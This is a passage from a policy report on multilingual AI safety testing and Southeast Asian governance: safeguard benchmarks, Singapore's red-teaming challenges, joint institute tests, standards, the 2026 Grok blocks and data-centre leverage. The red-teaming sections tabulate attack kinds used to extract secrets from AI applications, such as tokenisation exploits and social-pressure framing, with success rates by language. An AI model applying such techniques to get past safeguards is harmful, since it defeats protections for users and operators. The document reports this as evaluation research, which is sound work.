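- **Recall** is the share of harmful prompts that the safeguard blocks. Here it is 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent.
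- **Defence success rate** has the same formula as recall, so it is also 60 per cent.
- **F1** combines precision and recall: 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.69, or 69 per cent.

F1 is useful because a safeguard can get a perfect recall score by blocking everything. In this example, its precision would be only 20 per cent and its F1 33 per cent.

Precision also depends on how common harmful prompts are. If only 10 of every 1,000 prompts were harmful, as might happen on a bank's website, the same safeguard would block 6 harmful prompts and about 37 safe ones. Its precision would fall to 14 per cent, and many customers with ordinary questions would get a refusal. Good precision on a test full of harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will be tolerable in daily use.

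### Translated prompts and prompts written locally

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. The researchers used Google Translate to translate English prompts from existing collections into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. With the English originals, the test set has 266,444 prompts in ten languages. It includes 169,433 safe prompts, 80,601 harmful ones and 16,410 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

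Meta's safeguard LlamaGuard blocked 59 per cent of the plain harmful prompts in English and 50 per cent in the other nine languages. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 60 per cent in English and 29 per cent in the others. On jailbreaks, LlamaGuard blocked 41 per cent and OpenAI's tool 22 per cent. But the jailbreaks were in all ten languages, and Shan and Yang compared them with plain prompts in English, so the jailbreak figures don't separate the effect of the language from that of the jailbreak.

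They then turned SeaLLM, a language model for the region, into a safeguard of their own. It reached a defence success rate of 97 per cent, with 99 per cent precision, after training on two consumer graphics cards. That is encouraging for a university with little money, but the test probably overstates the safeguard's performance. The training and test prompts came from the same collections, with all the safe prompts from one and all the harmful ones from others, so the model may partly have learned to tell the collections apart by their style.

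Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) dealt with the translation problem by hiring 50 students who speak the region's languages. The team came from AI Singapore, the Thai institute VISTEC and Google. Their benchmark, *SEA-SafeguardBench*, has 21,640 prompts and answers in English, Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese.

One part of the dataset consists of general prompts from English collections, which the speakers corrected after machine translation. Another has safe and harmful prompts that they wrote about 1,338 local topics, such as festivals and public figures. LlamaGuard did not flag one of the harmful prompts, in which a Thai speaker asked for a post claiming that sky lanterns do not disturb flights. The last part has requests for content that encourages things people in a given country should not do.

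The researchers tested 20 safeguards and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A safeguard estimates how likely each prompt is to be harmful, and its operator sets the level above which it blocks a prompt. AUPRC summarises precision and recall across all possible levels, and 100 is a perfect score.

On average, scores were five to six points lower in the regional languages than in English, with the lowest scores in Tamil and Burmese. Even in English, scores were about 36 points lower on the last cultural part than on general prompts. This suggests that better translation would solve only a small part of the problem.

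However, the 36-point gap exaggerates the drop in performance, though the drop is still large. A safeguard that guessed at random would score about 58 on the general prompts, because 58 per cent of them are harmful, but only about 22 on that cultural part. On general prompts in the regional languages, LlamaGuard gets about three-quarters of the way from a random guesser's score to a perfect one, but on the cultural prompts it gets less than a third of the way.

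Annotators also disagreed about what counts as harmful, for example over criticism of the Thai royal family. They marked as harmful a request for a blog post arguing that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism in Myanmar. A safeguard trained on this label would block an ordinary argument for free speech. Developers who adopt local tests should therefore check who wrote the labels, since a government could describe criticism of itself as culturally inappropriate.

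### What SEA-Guard added

Many of the same researchers then built SEA-Guard, a family of safeguards trained on local material. They used AI models to generate about 870,000 examples per language on 53 cultural subjects and asked 32 native speakers to check samples. The speakers rated about 80 per cent of the samples good and 8 per cent poor, and most of the poor ones were in Burmese.

Tasawong and colleagues tested their new safeguard and several older ones on SEA-SafeguardBench. The table gives their AUPRC scores on prompts. "Cultural" refers to the last and hardest part of the benchmark.

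| Safeguard | General, English | General, regional languages | Cultural, English | Cultural, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B (Meta) | 93.9 | 90.4 | 55.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (Alibaba) | 94.8 | 91.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 86.0 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 95.9 | 93.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

SEA-Guard does best in every column, but on cultural prompts it beats a larger Google safeguard by only one to two points. The same team designed the benchmark and SEA-Guard, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing. Neither covers Khmer, Lao or Tetum, the most widely spoken language of Timor-Leste.

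### Whether newer chatbots have closed the gap

A weak safeguard matters less if the chatbot behind it refuses harmful requests anyway, so Tasawong and colleagues also measured how often chatbots gave safe answers. By 2025, the language gap on general prompts had almost disappeared for two of the models. GPT-4.1 gave safe answers 98.9 per cent of the time in English and 98.4 per cent in the regional languages, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.4 and 97.2 per cent. Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9 per cent in English but 83.6 per cent in the regional languages.

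On the prompts that local people wrote, a gap of about five points remained. GPT-4.1 fell from 86.7 per cent in English to 81.8 in the other languages, and Gemini from 92.2 to 87.1. But the researchers used one AI model to grade the English answers and a different one to grade the others, so part of the gap may come from the graders.

These results are too old to show how frontier models behave in late 2026. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still saw "emerging evidence" that safety can degrade outside English. A reasonable guess is that the best models now refuse obviously harmful requests about equally well in Thai and English, but still make more mistakes on local subjects and in the smallest languages. The older results are a better guide to the cheaper open models that many companies in the region run.

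### Singapore's red teaming challenges

Benchmarks test a model with a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make a model produce output it shouldn't, and change their approach when an attempt fails. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has organised two red-teaming exercises with partners from across Asia.

In November 2024, 54 experts from nine countries, five of them in Southeast Asia (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam), tested four AI models for stereotypes about gender, religion, ethnicity and other traits. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The experts wrote prompts as ordinary users would, rather than as attackers. In half a day they got 1,335 biased answers, 86 per cent of them with a single prompt, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. Questions with a flattering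 slant, such as who is richest or prettiest, were particularly effective at drawing out bias.

About 69 per cent of the biased answers came from prompts in regional languages, but this is not the rate at which those prompts produced biased answers. If the experts wrote 69 per cent of their prompts in regional languages, the models would have been just as biased in response to the other prompts. IMDA also warns that the experts' command of each language affected the result.

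The second exercise, in January 2026, recorded attempts as well as successes. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret information from simulated AI applications, which ran on two open models from Google and AI Singapore. They had the same seven tasks in English and in a language of their own country. The table shows the success rates from IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
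|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent through choice of words or language | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting how a model splits text into pieces | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or social customs | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

Two kinds of attack clearly worked better in the regional languages, one worked about equally well and another worked less well. The largest difference involved how models split text into short pieces, called tokens, before processing it. An unfamiliar script may break into long, irregular sequences of tokens, and the application may then fail to apply its instructions to all of them.

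IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, reports that one participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This is a single case, and IMDA also found that the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Participants also did the same tasks in both languages, so they may have found the tasks easier in the language they tried second.

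Vietnamese participants found a weakness they could exploit in Vietnamese within half an hour, but the same approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean participants had more success with everyday Malay than with formal translations from English. A developer cannot assume that a model is safe in Burmese just because it passed a test in Thai.

Ten of ASEAN's eleven members (all but Timor-Leste) supplied testers, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which have little AI policy of their own. IMDA organised the exercise and published the results, but it could not have done the testing without its partners' knowledge of their own languages.

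### The International Network's joint tests

Singapore has also brought language testing into the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network reports that one of the three tests in its first trial, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led in 2024, covered fourteen languages. The next exercise was entirely about languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes and government offices translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, of which only Malay is native to Southeast Asia. The prompts tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would help with violent crime, non-violent crime, or breaches of privacy or intellectual property, and how well they resisted jailbreaks.

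Protections were slightly weaker in the other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. Jailbreak protection was the weakest. In Malay, the models sometimes drifted into a similar language, or warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The institutes based the results on only one run per language and had few people to check the answers. They also did not disclose which model had which score, so a Malaysian bank could not use the report to choose between them.

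An AI model graded all the answers, and people then regraded them. Vij and colleagues concluded that the automated grader was a promising start but that people were still needed, especially where the harm was subtle. The AI and human grades differed most in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Japanese has far more text online than Burmese or Khmer, so the amount of text a language has online is a poor guide to whether an automated grader will work in it.

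A later exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a payment system. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. Singapore's part had 158 tasks in nine languages and used simulated tools so that no real money moved.

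Two AI models, one of which officially supported only English, graded the agents, and people checked the grades. The discrepancy rate is the share of tasks on which a person and an AI grader disagree about whether the agent passed. If they disagree on 30 of 150 tasks, the rate is 20 per cent. If a person decides that an agent carried out part of a fraud and the AI grader decides that it carried out all of it, the rate does not include the disagreement, because both answers count as a fail.

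Fraud is the AI harm Southeast Asia is best known for, but the nine languages did not include Thai, Burmese, Khmer, Malay or Vietnamese. Kenya, which takes part in the network, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation. Cambodia or the Philippines could offer similar tasks for the network's next exercise, drawn from police records of scams.

### Why evidence may be a small state's cheapest route

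One reason to do this kind of testing is its low cost. The language exercise used about 700 prompts per language on two models, which makes about 1,400 answers in each language. Grading them at two minutes each would take one person about 47 hours and cost roughly $840 at $18 an hour, the rate Tasawong and colleagues paid. Having three people grade every answer would cost about $2,500, less than a return trip from Vientiane to Geneva for one official, including a week in a hotel.

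Writing the prompts and running the models would add to this cost, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the $37 million for Singapore's centre. The results also remain useful after publication, whereas a delegation has to travel again for the next meeting.

Developers have their own reasons to read such test results. Criminals anywhere can exploit a model's weakness in Thai, as Ee and Kraprayoon pointed out, and a company would rather learn of it from a university in Bangkok than from a news report.

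Finding qualified people can be harder than paying them. SEA-SafeguardBench left out Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste because it found no annotators there who met its requirements. A month after the paper came out, however, five Cambodians and four Laotians who were fluent in English took part in IMDA's challenge in Singapore. So there are at least a few qualified people, and a ministry could put researchers in touch with them.

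### What has changed because of the tests

The best evidence of influence so far is the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, which cites both the network's language exercise and Singapore's 2024 challenge. The Forum advises developers to check automated graders separately in each language, report results by language instead of as one average, and have native speakers do the red teaming. This advice closely matches the lessons the institutes drew, and the brief uses their exercise to show that automated graders can be wrong.

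Singapore's tests therefore reached the leading developers' trade body. They may not have changed the Forum's advice, because the brief also relies on academic research from elsewhere, and the Forum might have reached similar conclusions without Singapore.

Other possible signs are weaker. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, developers recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages, but India, the host, has many languages of its own. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that these voluntary commitments could become a box-checking exercise. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, plans to add Malay and Tamil to AILuminate, a widely used safety benchmark. The network had already translated some of AILuminate's prompts into Malay for its language exercise, but MLCommons may have had its own reasons for choosing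 the language.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes multilingual safety as an underdeveloped research area, according to the Forum. The Singapore Consensus lists the subject as a research priority, which is less surprising because Singapore hosted the meeting that produced the document.

There appears to be no public case of a developer retraining a model, repairing a filter or delaying a release because of one of these tests. Google is the developer most likely to make such a change, since its staff helped write SEA-SafeguardBench and it supplied a model for the 2026 challenge. IMDA could make the tests' influence easier to prove by sending each developer its model's failures, waiting six months, then repeating the test on the next version and naming the models in the report.

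GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that IMDA officials see the findings as an uncomfortable reality for developers and policymakers across ASEAN. Local companies may respond sooner than Google, because they can make some repairs without waiting for it. IMDA's report suggests changes that a small firm, such as a shop in Phnom Penh, could make to its own chatbot, including adding an extra filter on answers and testing each language separately.

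### Who tests for severe risks

Critics could object that this work gives Southeast Asia a minor role, in which it reports stereotypes and cultural mistakes while American and British institutes decide what counts as a severe danger and how to measure it. The joint test of agents fits this pattern, since Singapore led the tests for fraud and Britain led those for cyberattacks. Singapore's 2024 challenge was about bias, which the British institute has said it will not focus on. If the region becomes known for such tests, others may not consult it on anything else.

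The objection is valid for most of the work so far. But in its brief on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum argues that models also need to be tested for these dangers in languages other than English. Most such tests are in English, while attackers can use any language, and some technical knowledge is easier to find in other languages. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen in English might help in Vietnamese.

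Tests for severe risks measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. To measure this for a Thai speaker, testers must know what that person could already find in Thai with a search engine. They should also know local conditions, because an answer that would be of little use in a country with strict controls on biological materials could be dangerous in one without them. Thai and Vietnamese scientists are well placed to supply both kinds of knowledge.

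Testing for dangerous capabilities in Southeast Asian languages would cost much more than checking for stereotypes. Graders need to be native speakers who understand microbiology or network security, and few people meet both requirements. The tests themselves could help an attacker, so institutes have to keep them secret and vet everyone who handles them. American export controls may prevent a Vietnamese scientist from seeing some of the questions.

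The Forum regards AI safety institutes as natural partners for such tests. Singapore's institute could set up a secure room and invite a few specialists from neighbouring countries to work there. The specialists could test whether a model gives more dangerous help in Thai, Vietnamese or Indonesian than in English. They could write new questions from their own knowledge, which would avoid some of the export restrictions.

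## Bargaining power: standards, market access and data centres

Bargaining power is the ability to make another party worse off if it refuses a request. Test results work by persuasion, and a developer can agree with them and still do nothing. For example, researchers might convince Google that a filter misses threats written in Thai slang without getting the filter repaired. If a Thai regulator bargains by keeping the product off the market until Google repairs the filter, Google may comply even if it thinks the regulator is wrong.

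Southeast Asian states have three possible sources of bargaining power: votes on technical standards, access to their consumers, and the land and electricity that data centres need. Using access to consumers as leverage has a drawback for the government. Blocking a chatbot hurts the people who rely on it, and a company will not take the threat seriously if it knows the government cannot accept that harm.

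### How SC 42 writes a standard

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, holds a full meeting twice a year. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. India's standards body, the Bureau of Indian Standards, and ISO describe the main stages of its work:

1. **Proposal.** The committee's member countries vote on whether to start work on a standard.
2. **Working draft.** Experts registered in a working group write the text.
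3. **Committee stage.** The draft goes to all the member countries, which comment through committees at home.
4. **Enquiry.** ISO sends the draft to its full members around the world, which have three months to vote.

On the enquiry ballot, each country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as China's. A draft passes if two-thirds of SC 42's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Suppose 36 participating members and 12 other countries vote. The draft needs 24 of the 36, and 13 negative votes out of 48 would stop it. Six Southeast Asian standards bodies that objected would need only seven allies to block it, and the draft's supporters would then have to negotiate with them. But ISO does not count a negative vote without technical reasons, so each objector needs someone who understands the text.

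Singapore is a participating member of SC 42, according to IMDA's *Participation in international standardisation*. Participating members must vote on drafts, while observers can follow the work and comment. Indonesia sits on SC 42's parent committee, which covers information technology. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) listed 29 participating members and six observers for that committee's May 2025 meeting in Singapore, and Indonesia and Singapore were the only Southeast Asian states among them. Full ISO members such as Vietnam can still vote on a draft at the enquiry stage, even if they took no part in writing it.

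By then, however, experts have settled most of the content. A country gains more influence if one of its people edits the draft, because the editor has to reflect what the working group decides but also chooses the wording that everyone else reacts to. In October 2024, for example, SC 42 backed a Chinese nominee, Wanzhong Ma, as editor of a proposed standard for describing machine learning models, according to a resolution reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

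Most governments can afford to send an expert. An engineer who earns $80,000 a year and spends a quarter of their time on one standard for three years costs $60,000 in salary. Six trips at $4,000 each bring the total to $84,000. Keeping the same engineer on the job for three years is harder, since a bank or technology company may offer a better salary.

ASEAN could also follow SC 42's work as a bloc through liaison status, which gives access to the work but no vote. ISO lists the European Commission and the European Parliament among the organisations with this status, but no ASEAN body.

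### Singapore's draft on testing chatbots

In April 2026 SC 42 met in Southeast Asia for the first time. Singapore used the meeting to promote its proposed standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The standard would set out common methods for benchmarks and red teaming so that other testers can repeat a test and compare the results. It builds on tools that Singapore had already developed, much as the ASEAN Guide did.

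ISO lists the project as a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Committees normally approve technical specifications themselves, without a worldwide ballot. Southeast Asian states outside SC 42 would therefore have no vote on the one AI standard their neighbour proposed. The document also covers only systems that take in and produce text, so it would not help a regulator test a tool that makes fake photographs.

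MLex (2026) reported that officials at the April meeting called for more participation by emerging economies. The week before the meeting, ANSI ran a three-day training course in Singapore for countries in East Asia and the Pacific. ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026) lists speakers from the US embassy and the State Department. Such a course is useful to a Laotian delegate who is new to standards work, but the United States also has an interest in how the participants later vote.

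An older ISO guide describes another option called twinning, in which a developed country's standards body shares a role with one from a developing country. The shared role can be as senior as committee chair. Singapore could pair with Cambodia or Vietnam on its own project and let an engineer from the partner country learn the work by helping to edit the text.

Any such standard gives a government bargaining power only once a regulator or a large customer insists on it.

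### AI Verify and the American framework

AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework, shows how far a government can get without making testing mandatory. The framework, announced in May 2022, combines a list of checks under 11 principles, such as fairness, security and human oversight, with software that runs technical tests. A company can test its own systems or hire someone else to do it. AI Verify reports how a system performed but does not pass or fail it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*.

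The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups a company's tasks under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. That October, NIST and Singapore's IMDA issued a "crosswalk", a table that matches NIST's framework with IMDA's. It was the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*.

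A company with an AI Verify report can use the crosswalk to look up which parts of NIST's American framework it has already covered. The match isn't one to one. For instance, a single Singaporean check on accountability corresponds to two categories in NIST's framework. The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them.

The first crosswalk dealt with older kinds of AI, mainly systems that classify or predict. NIST (2025) and IMDA published a second one, for generative AI, in May 2025. The seven-page document matches numbered actions in the American guidance, often one by one, with numbered checks in AI Verify. The work therefore continued after the US president changed that January, perhaps because it was technical and required neither government to change a law.

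The crosswalks save companies work and may have made American officials take Singapore's methods more seriously. But they are not binding, and a developer that ignores both frameworks loses nothing unless a customer cares about them. ASEAN states could easily copy the method. A crosswalk between Vietnam's compulsory assessments and AI Verify would be more useful to companies, because a Vietnamese regulator can refuse a high-risk product that has not passed its assessment.

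### The Grok blocks of January 2026

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines used their strongest form of bargaining power when they blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, over sexual deepfakes of women and children.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission first tried to get the company to act without a block. X Corp replied on 7 and 9 January, but its replies relied on users to report abuse. The commission objected that the replies did not address the risks in the tool's design and operation, according to Marketing-Interactive (2026). On 8 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers.

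Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualised images* (2026). Her ministry asked X for an immediate explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images* (2026). Malaysia also blocked Grok that weekend, and the Philippines followed within days.

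Malaysia required the company to put effective safeguards in place, particularly to protect women and children, before it would restore access. By early February all three governments had lifted their blocks after the company promised further safeguards, but Indonesia reserved the right to block Grok again.

The three governments were not solely responsible for the changes. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere in Asia had also condemned the images, and some had opened inquiries. The limit to paying subscribers came two days before the first block, so the blocks cannot have caused it. The later promises are better evidence of the governments' influence, because the company made them to governments that were blocking its product.

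The episode still matters for the region. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which have about three-fifths of Southeast Asia's people, acted within days of one another without an ASEAN decision. They also asked for a change in the product itself, which goes further than anything in ASEAN's voluntary guides.

Grok was an easy target, however, because its users could switch to several other chatbots and few politicians anywhere would defend sexual images of children. A government would find it much harder to keep blocking a model that half the call centres in Manila relied on. People can also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

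### What a market is worth to a developer

Whether a company complies with a government's rules depends partly on how much money it would lose by leaving the market. As an illustration, suppose a developer earns a profit of $18 a year from each paying subscriber, and a government requires a yearly safety test that costs $2 million. Staying is profitable if the market has more than about 111,000 paying subscribers.

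| Market | Subscribers | Profit before testing | Profit after testing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small state | 60,000 | $1.1 million | –$0.9 million | Leave |
| One large state | 600,000 | $10.8 million | $8.8 million | Comply |
| All eleven states, one shared test | 2,000,000 | $36 million | $34 million | Comply |
| All eleven states, eleven different tests | 2,000,000 | $36 million | $14 million | Comply in large states, leave small ones |

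The small state gains most from a shared test, because it would lose the chatbot if it required the test alone but gets a tested one as part of the bloc. The large state gains little, since it could have imposed the test by itself, so it may not want to spend time negotiating with ten neighbours. In the last row, every government insists on its own version of the test. The developer still makes money in the region as a whole, but it decides market by market and drops those that do not cover the $2 million.

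In practice, a developer might pay for an unprofitable test to protect its reputation, or refuse a cheap one because it fears that fifty other governments will ask for the same. A company that offers its chatbot for free to gain users may also care about a country with few paying subscribers.

Bargaining power also runs out as demands become more expensive to meet. If a government wanted the developer to retrain its model at a cost of $50 million a year, even the whole bloc's $36 million would not be enough. Southeast Asian states would then need allies with larger markets, such as India, Japan or the European Union.

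### Hosting data centres in Johor and elsewhere

Southeast Asia also hosts a growing number of the data centres where companies train and run AI models. In 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand, and Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysia, according to *Beyond the Matrix*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud have also been investing in the region. Much of Malaysia's construction is in Johor, a state that lies across a narrow strait from Singapore and has more land to spare than Singapore does.

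A host government controls building permits, electricity and water, and its bargaining power grows once a company has invested. Political economists call this pattern the obsolescing bargain. Suppose a data centre costs $2 billion, with $600 million spent on the building and power supply and the rest on chips. Before construction, Malaysia has to compete with Thailand for the project and may drop a reporting duty that would cost the operator $5 million a year. Once the centre is running, the operator would lose most of the $600 million by leaving, so it will probably accept the duty.

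That does not give Malaysia much say over the models. If it cut off a data centre that runs a chatbot, the developer could send users' questions to computers in another country. The service might become slower or more expensive, but the model would behave as before. The operator may not know what its customers are doing, because it often rents out computing power without seeing their data.

Training is different, because a very large training run needs thousands of chips in one place for weeks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and South Korea uses 10²⁶ as one of its criteria (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). If each chip manages 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold in 29 days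 and the Korean one in 290.

Malaysia could require data centre operators to report any customer that rents 10,000 chips for a month. Officials would learn that someone was training a powerful model in Johor, and could ask who it was and what safety tests they planned. The rule would miss developers that split the work between several countries, and would apply only to the few customers that train at this scale. But it would give a Southeast Asian government some contact with a developer before a model's release, which it otherwise almost never has.

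### Who controls the chips

Hosting data centres also exposes a country to decisions in Washington, because American companies design most of the best AI chips and the US government restricts their export. According to CSIS, a Wall Street Journal investigation in June 2025 found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysia and used restricted American chips in data centres there to train models for China. The US government was then considering tighter limits on chip sales to both Malaysia and Thailand.

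Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips the following month. In this case the data centres gave the United States power over Malaysia, because Malaysia had to protect its supply of chips. A data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, so the host remains exposed to this pressure long after construction ends.

CSIS argues that outsiders can exploit weak oversight of data centres, and that ASEAN should add rules on AI chips and cross-border data to its framework. The commentary focuses mainly on American competition with China, which may not concern a Malaysian official. But the official has other reasons to want data centres to keep records of their large customers. Malaysia could use the records to show Washington that a centre isn't helping anyone evade export controls, and its own safety officials could use them to see who is training large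 models. Requiring these records is the easiest condition on data centres for a host country to defend.

For now, data centres give the region less influence over AI safety than its consumers do. Laos and Timor-Leste cannot expect many large data centres, and governments competing for investment have a reason to set weaker conditions than their rivals. Johor's advantage would grow if land and electricity became scarce elsewhere.

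### Twenty middle powers and their rules

If the region's market is too small to make developers meet the most expensive demands, its governments could join others in the same position. Writers on AI policy often call such countries middle powers. Schwab and colleagues use the term for places that host no frontier developer but have influence because of their market, their sway over neighbours or their part in international talks. The broader claim is that middle powers can shape AI together because developers need to sell in their markets.

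Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI that 20 such jurisdictions, including the European Union, had written by the end of July 2026. They looked at four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills.

Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are legally binding, and the European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have none. Only six of the 136 provisions on testing are binding, and 90 allow or require a company to assess itself. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no country outside the EU makes a developer test its model, but their detailed findings include a South Korean law that applies to developers. No developer outside the EU has a binding duty to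 report incidents, a subject that Singapore and Cambodia both raised in 2026.

Singapore is the only Southeast Asian state in the study. Its 13 documents contain 27 provisions and cover all four areas, though only one provision is on assessing large-scale risks. Schwab and colleagues group Singapore with India as countries that publish good testing methods but don't require anyone to use them. In AI Verify, Singapore asks developers to consider, before release, whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Few documents outside the EU include this step, and in AI Verify it is voluntary.

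The researchers chose countries partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the absence of Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam is not evidence about those countries' rules. Including Vietnam's binding AI law might have made the region look stricter, though that law, like most of the rules in the study, deals mostly with AI in use.

### Critics of the middle-power argument

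Schwab and colleagues also summarise objections to the idea that middle powers can constrain frontier developers. Anton Leicht argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, that no international agreement can bind the United States, and that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people deploy AI. Writers at Chatham House, a London think tank, expect serious coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, because private companies hold the information about what models can do.

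Another critic, Christoph, thinks developers can satisfy strict countries too easily. When the EU passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems for everyone because running two versions cost more. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code have reason to follow it worldwide.

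Both can be right about different demands. A company can switch off an image tool in Jakarta and leave it on in Chicago, so a block like Indonesia's may protect only Indonesians. But if a developer removes dangerous biological knowledge during training, everyone who uses the model benefits. The changes that would help other countries most are also the most expensive, so middle powers have the least bargaining power over them.

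Leicht's advice fits what most of these governments already do, as Schwab and colleagues point out. It also fits the Grok case, in which three governments controlled access to a product and left its training alone. But his objection is weaker against demands for information. A developer that has already tested its model can easily share the results with Malaysia, and might well do so to keep a large customer.

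A government could set requirements for AI companies as a customer. Japan introduced guidelines in 2026 that require suppliers of generative AI to the state to go through check sheets, with a verification step before release and another after a major update. The guidelines create no legal duty for anyone else, but a company that wants the contract has to comply. Financial regulators can exert similar pressure through banks, since a bank that ignores their guidance on AI suppliers risks trouble at its next inspection.

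Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam could adopt one such check sheet without a treaty or an ASEAN vote. They might ask developers for safety test results in their national languages and a named contact for incidents, and accept an AI Verify report as part of the evidence. A developer that refused would lose four government customers at once. The ministries would have to be willing to buy from a competitor, which is easier for an office chatbot than for a cyber defence tool that only one or two companies can supply.

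## Working with both the United States and China

A Southeast Asian government that threatens to drop an American AI supplier usually has a Chinese replacement in mind, so the threat works best for a government on good terms with both countries. The United States and China increasingly look to Southeast Asia for AI partners, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). Each now leads a group of friendly states. By July 2026, seven of ASEAN's eleven members had joined one of these groups, and none had joined both.

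### Non-alignment and hedging

A non-aligned government refuses to ally with either the United States or China, while a hedging government keeps ties with both, and may accept something from each, in case one proves unreliable.

The labels governments use don't reliably show which of these approaches they practise. All eleven ASEAN members belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which grew out of the Cold War, but the Philippines and Thailand also have defence treaties with the United States. Eco-Business' *Southeast Asia and AI adoption* describes the region's search for autonomy in AI as a return to Cold War strategies, and asks whether it can succeed. The answer differs for models, chips and safety standards.

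Governments can fairly easily hedge against losing access to an AI model. Suppose a ministry runs its public chatbot on one American model and has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access, perhaps because of a new export rule. If a sudden loss would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the ministry keeps a Chinese model on standby, with an independent 10 per cent chance of losing that one, the chance of losing both in a given year is 1 per cent and the expected loss falls to $50,000. The standby is worth having if it costs less than $450,000 a year.

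This assumes the two risks are independent. If the US government cut off ministries for using Chinese models, keeping one as a standby would make a ministry more likely to lose access to American models. A model the ministry has downloaded is safer, since nobody else can switch it off. AI Singapore, for example, has built versions of its SEA-LION model on open models from both Google and Alibaba. Strict non-alignment would be far more limiting, because a government that refused both American and Chinese models would have to do without the most capable ones.

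Southeast Asian states find it much harder to hedge between the two countries on chips, since the US government controls exports of most of the best ones. On 16 November 2026 it further restricted China's access to them, including in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The operator of a data centre in Johor with both American and Chinese customers may now have to choose between them.

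A developer can meet both Chinese and American safety standards, and the main extra work is a second test. But if a government buys only from "trusted" suppliers and decides whom to trust by nationality, a developer from an excluded country cannot qualify by passing tests.

### China's initiative, organisation and AI centre

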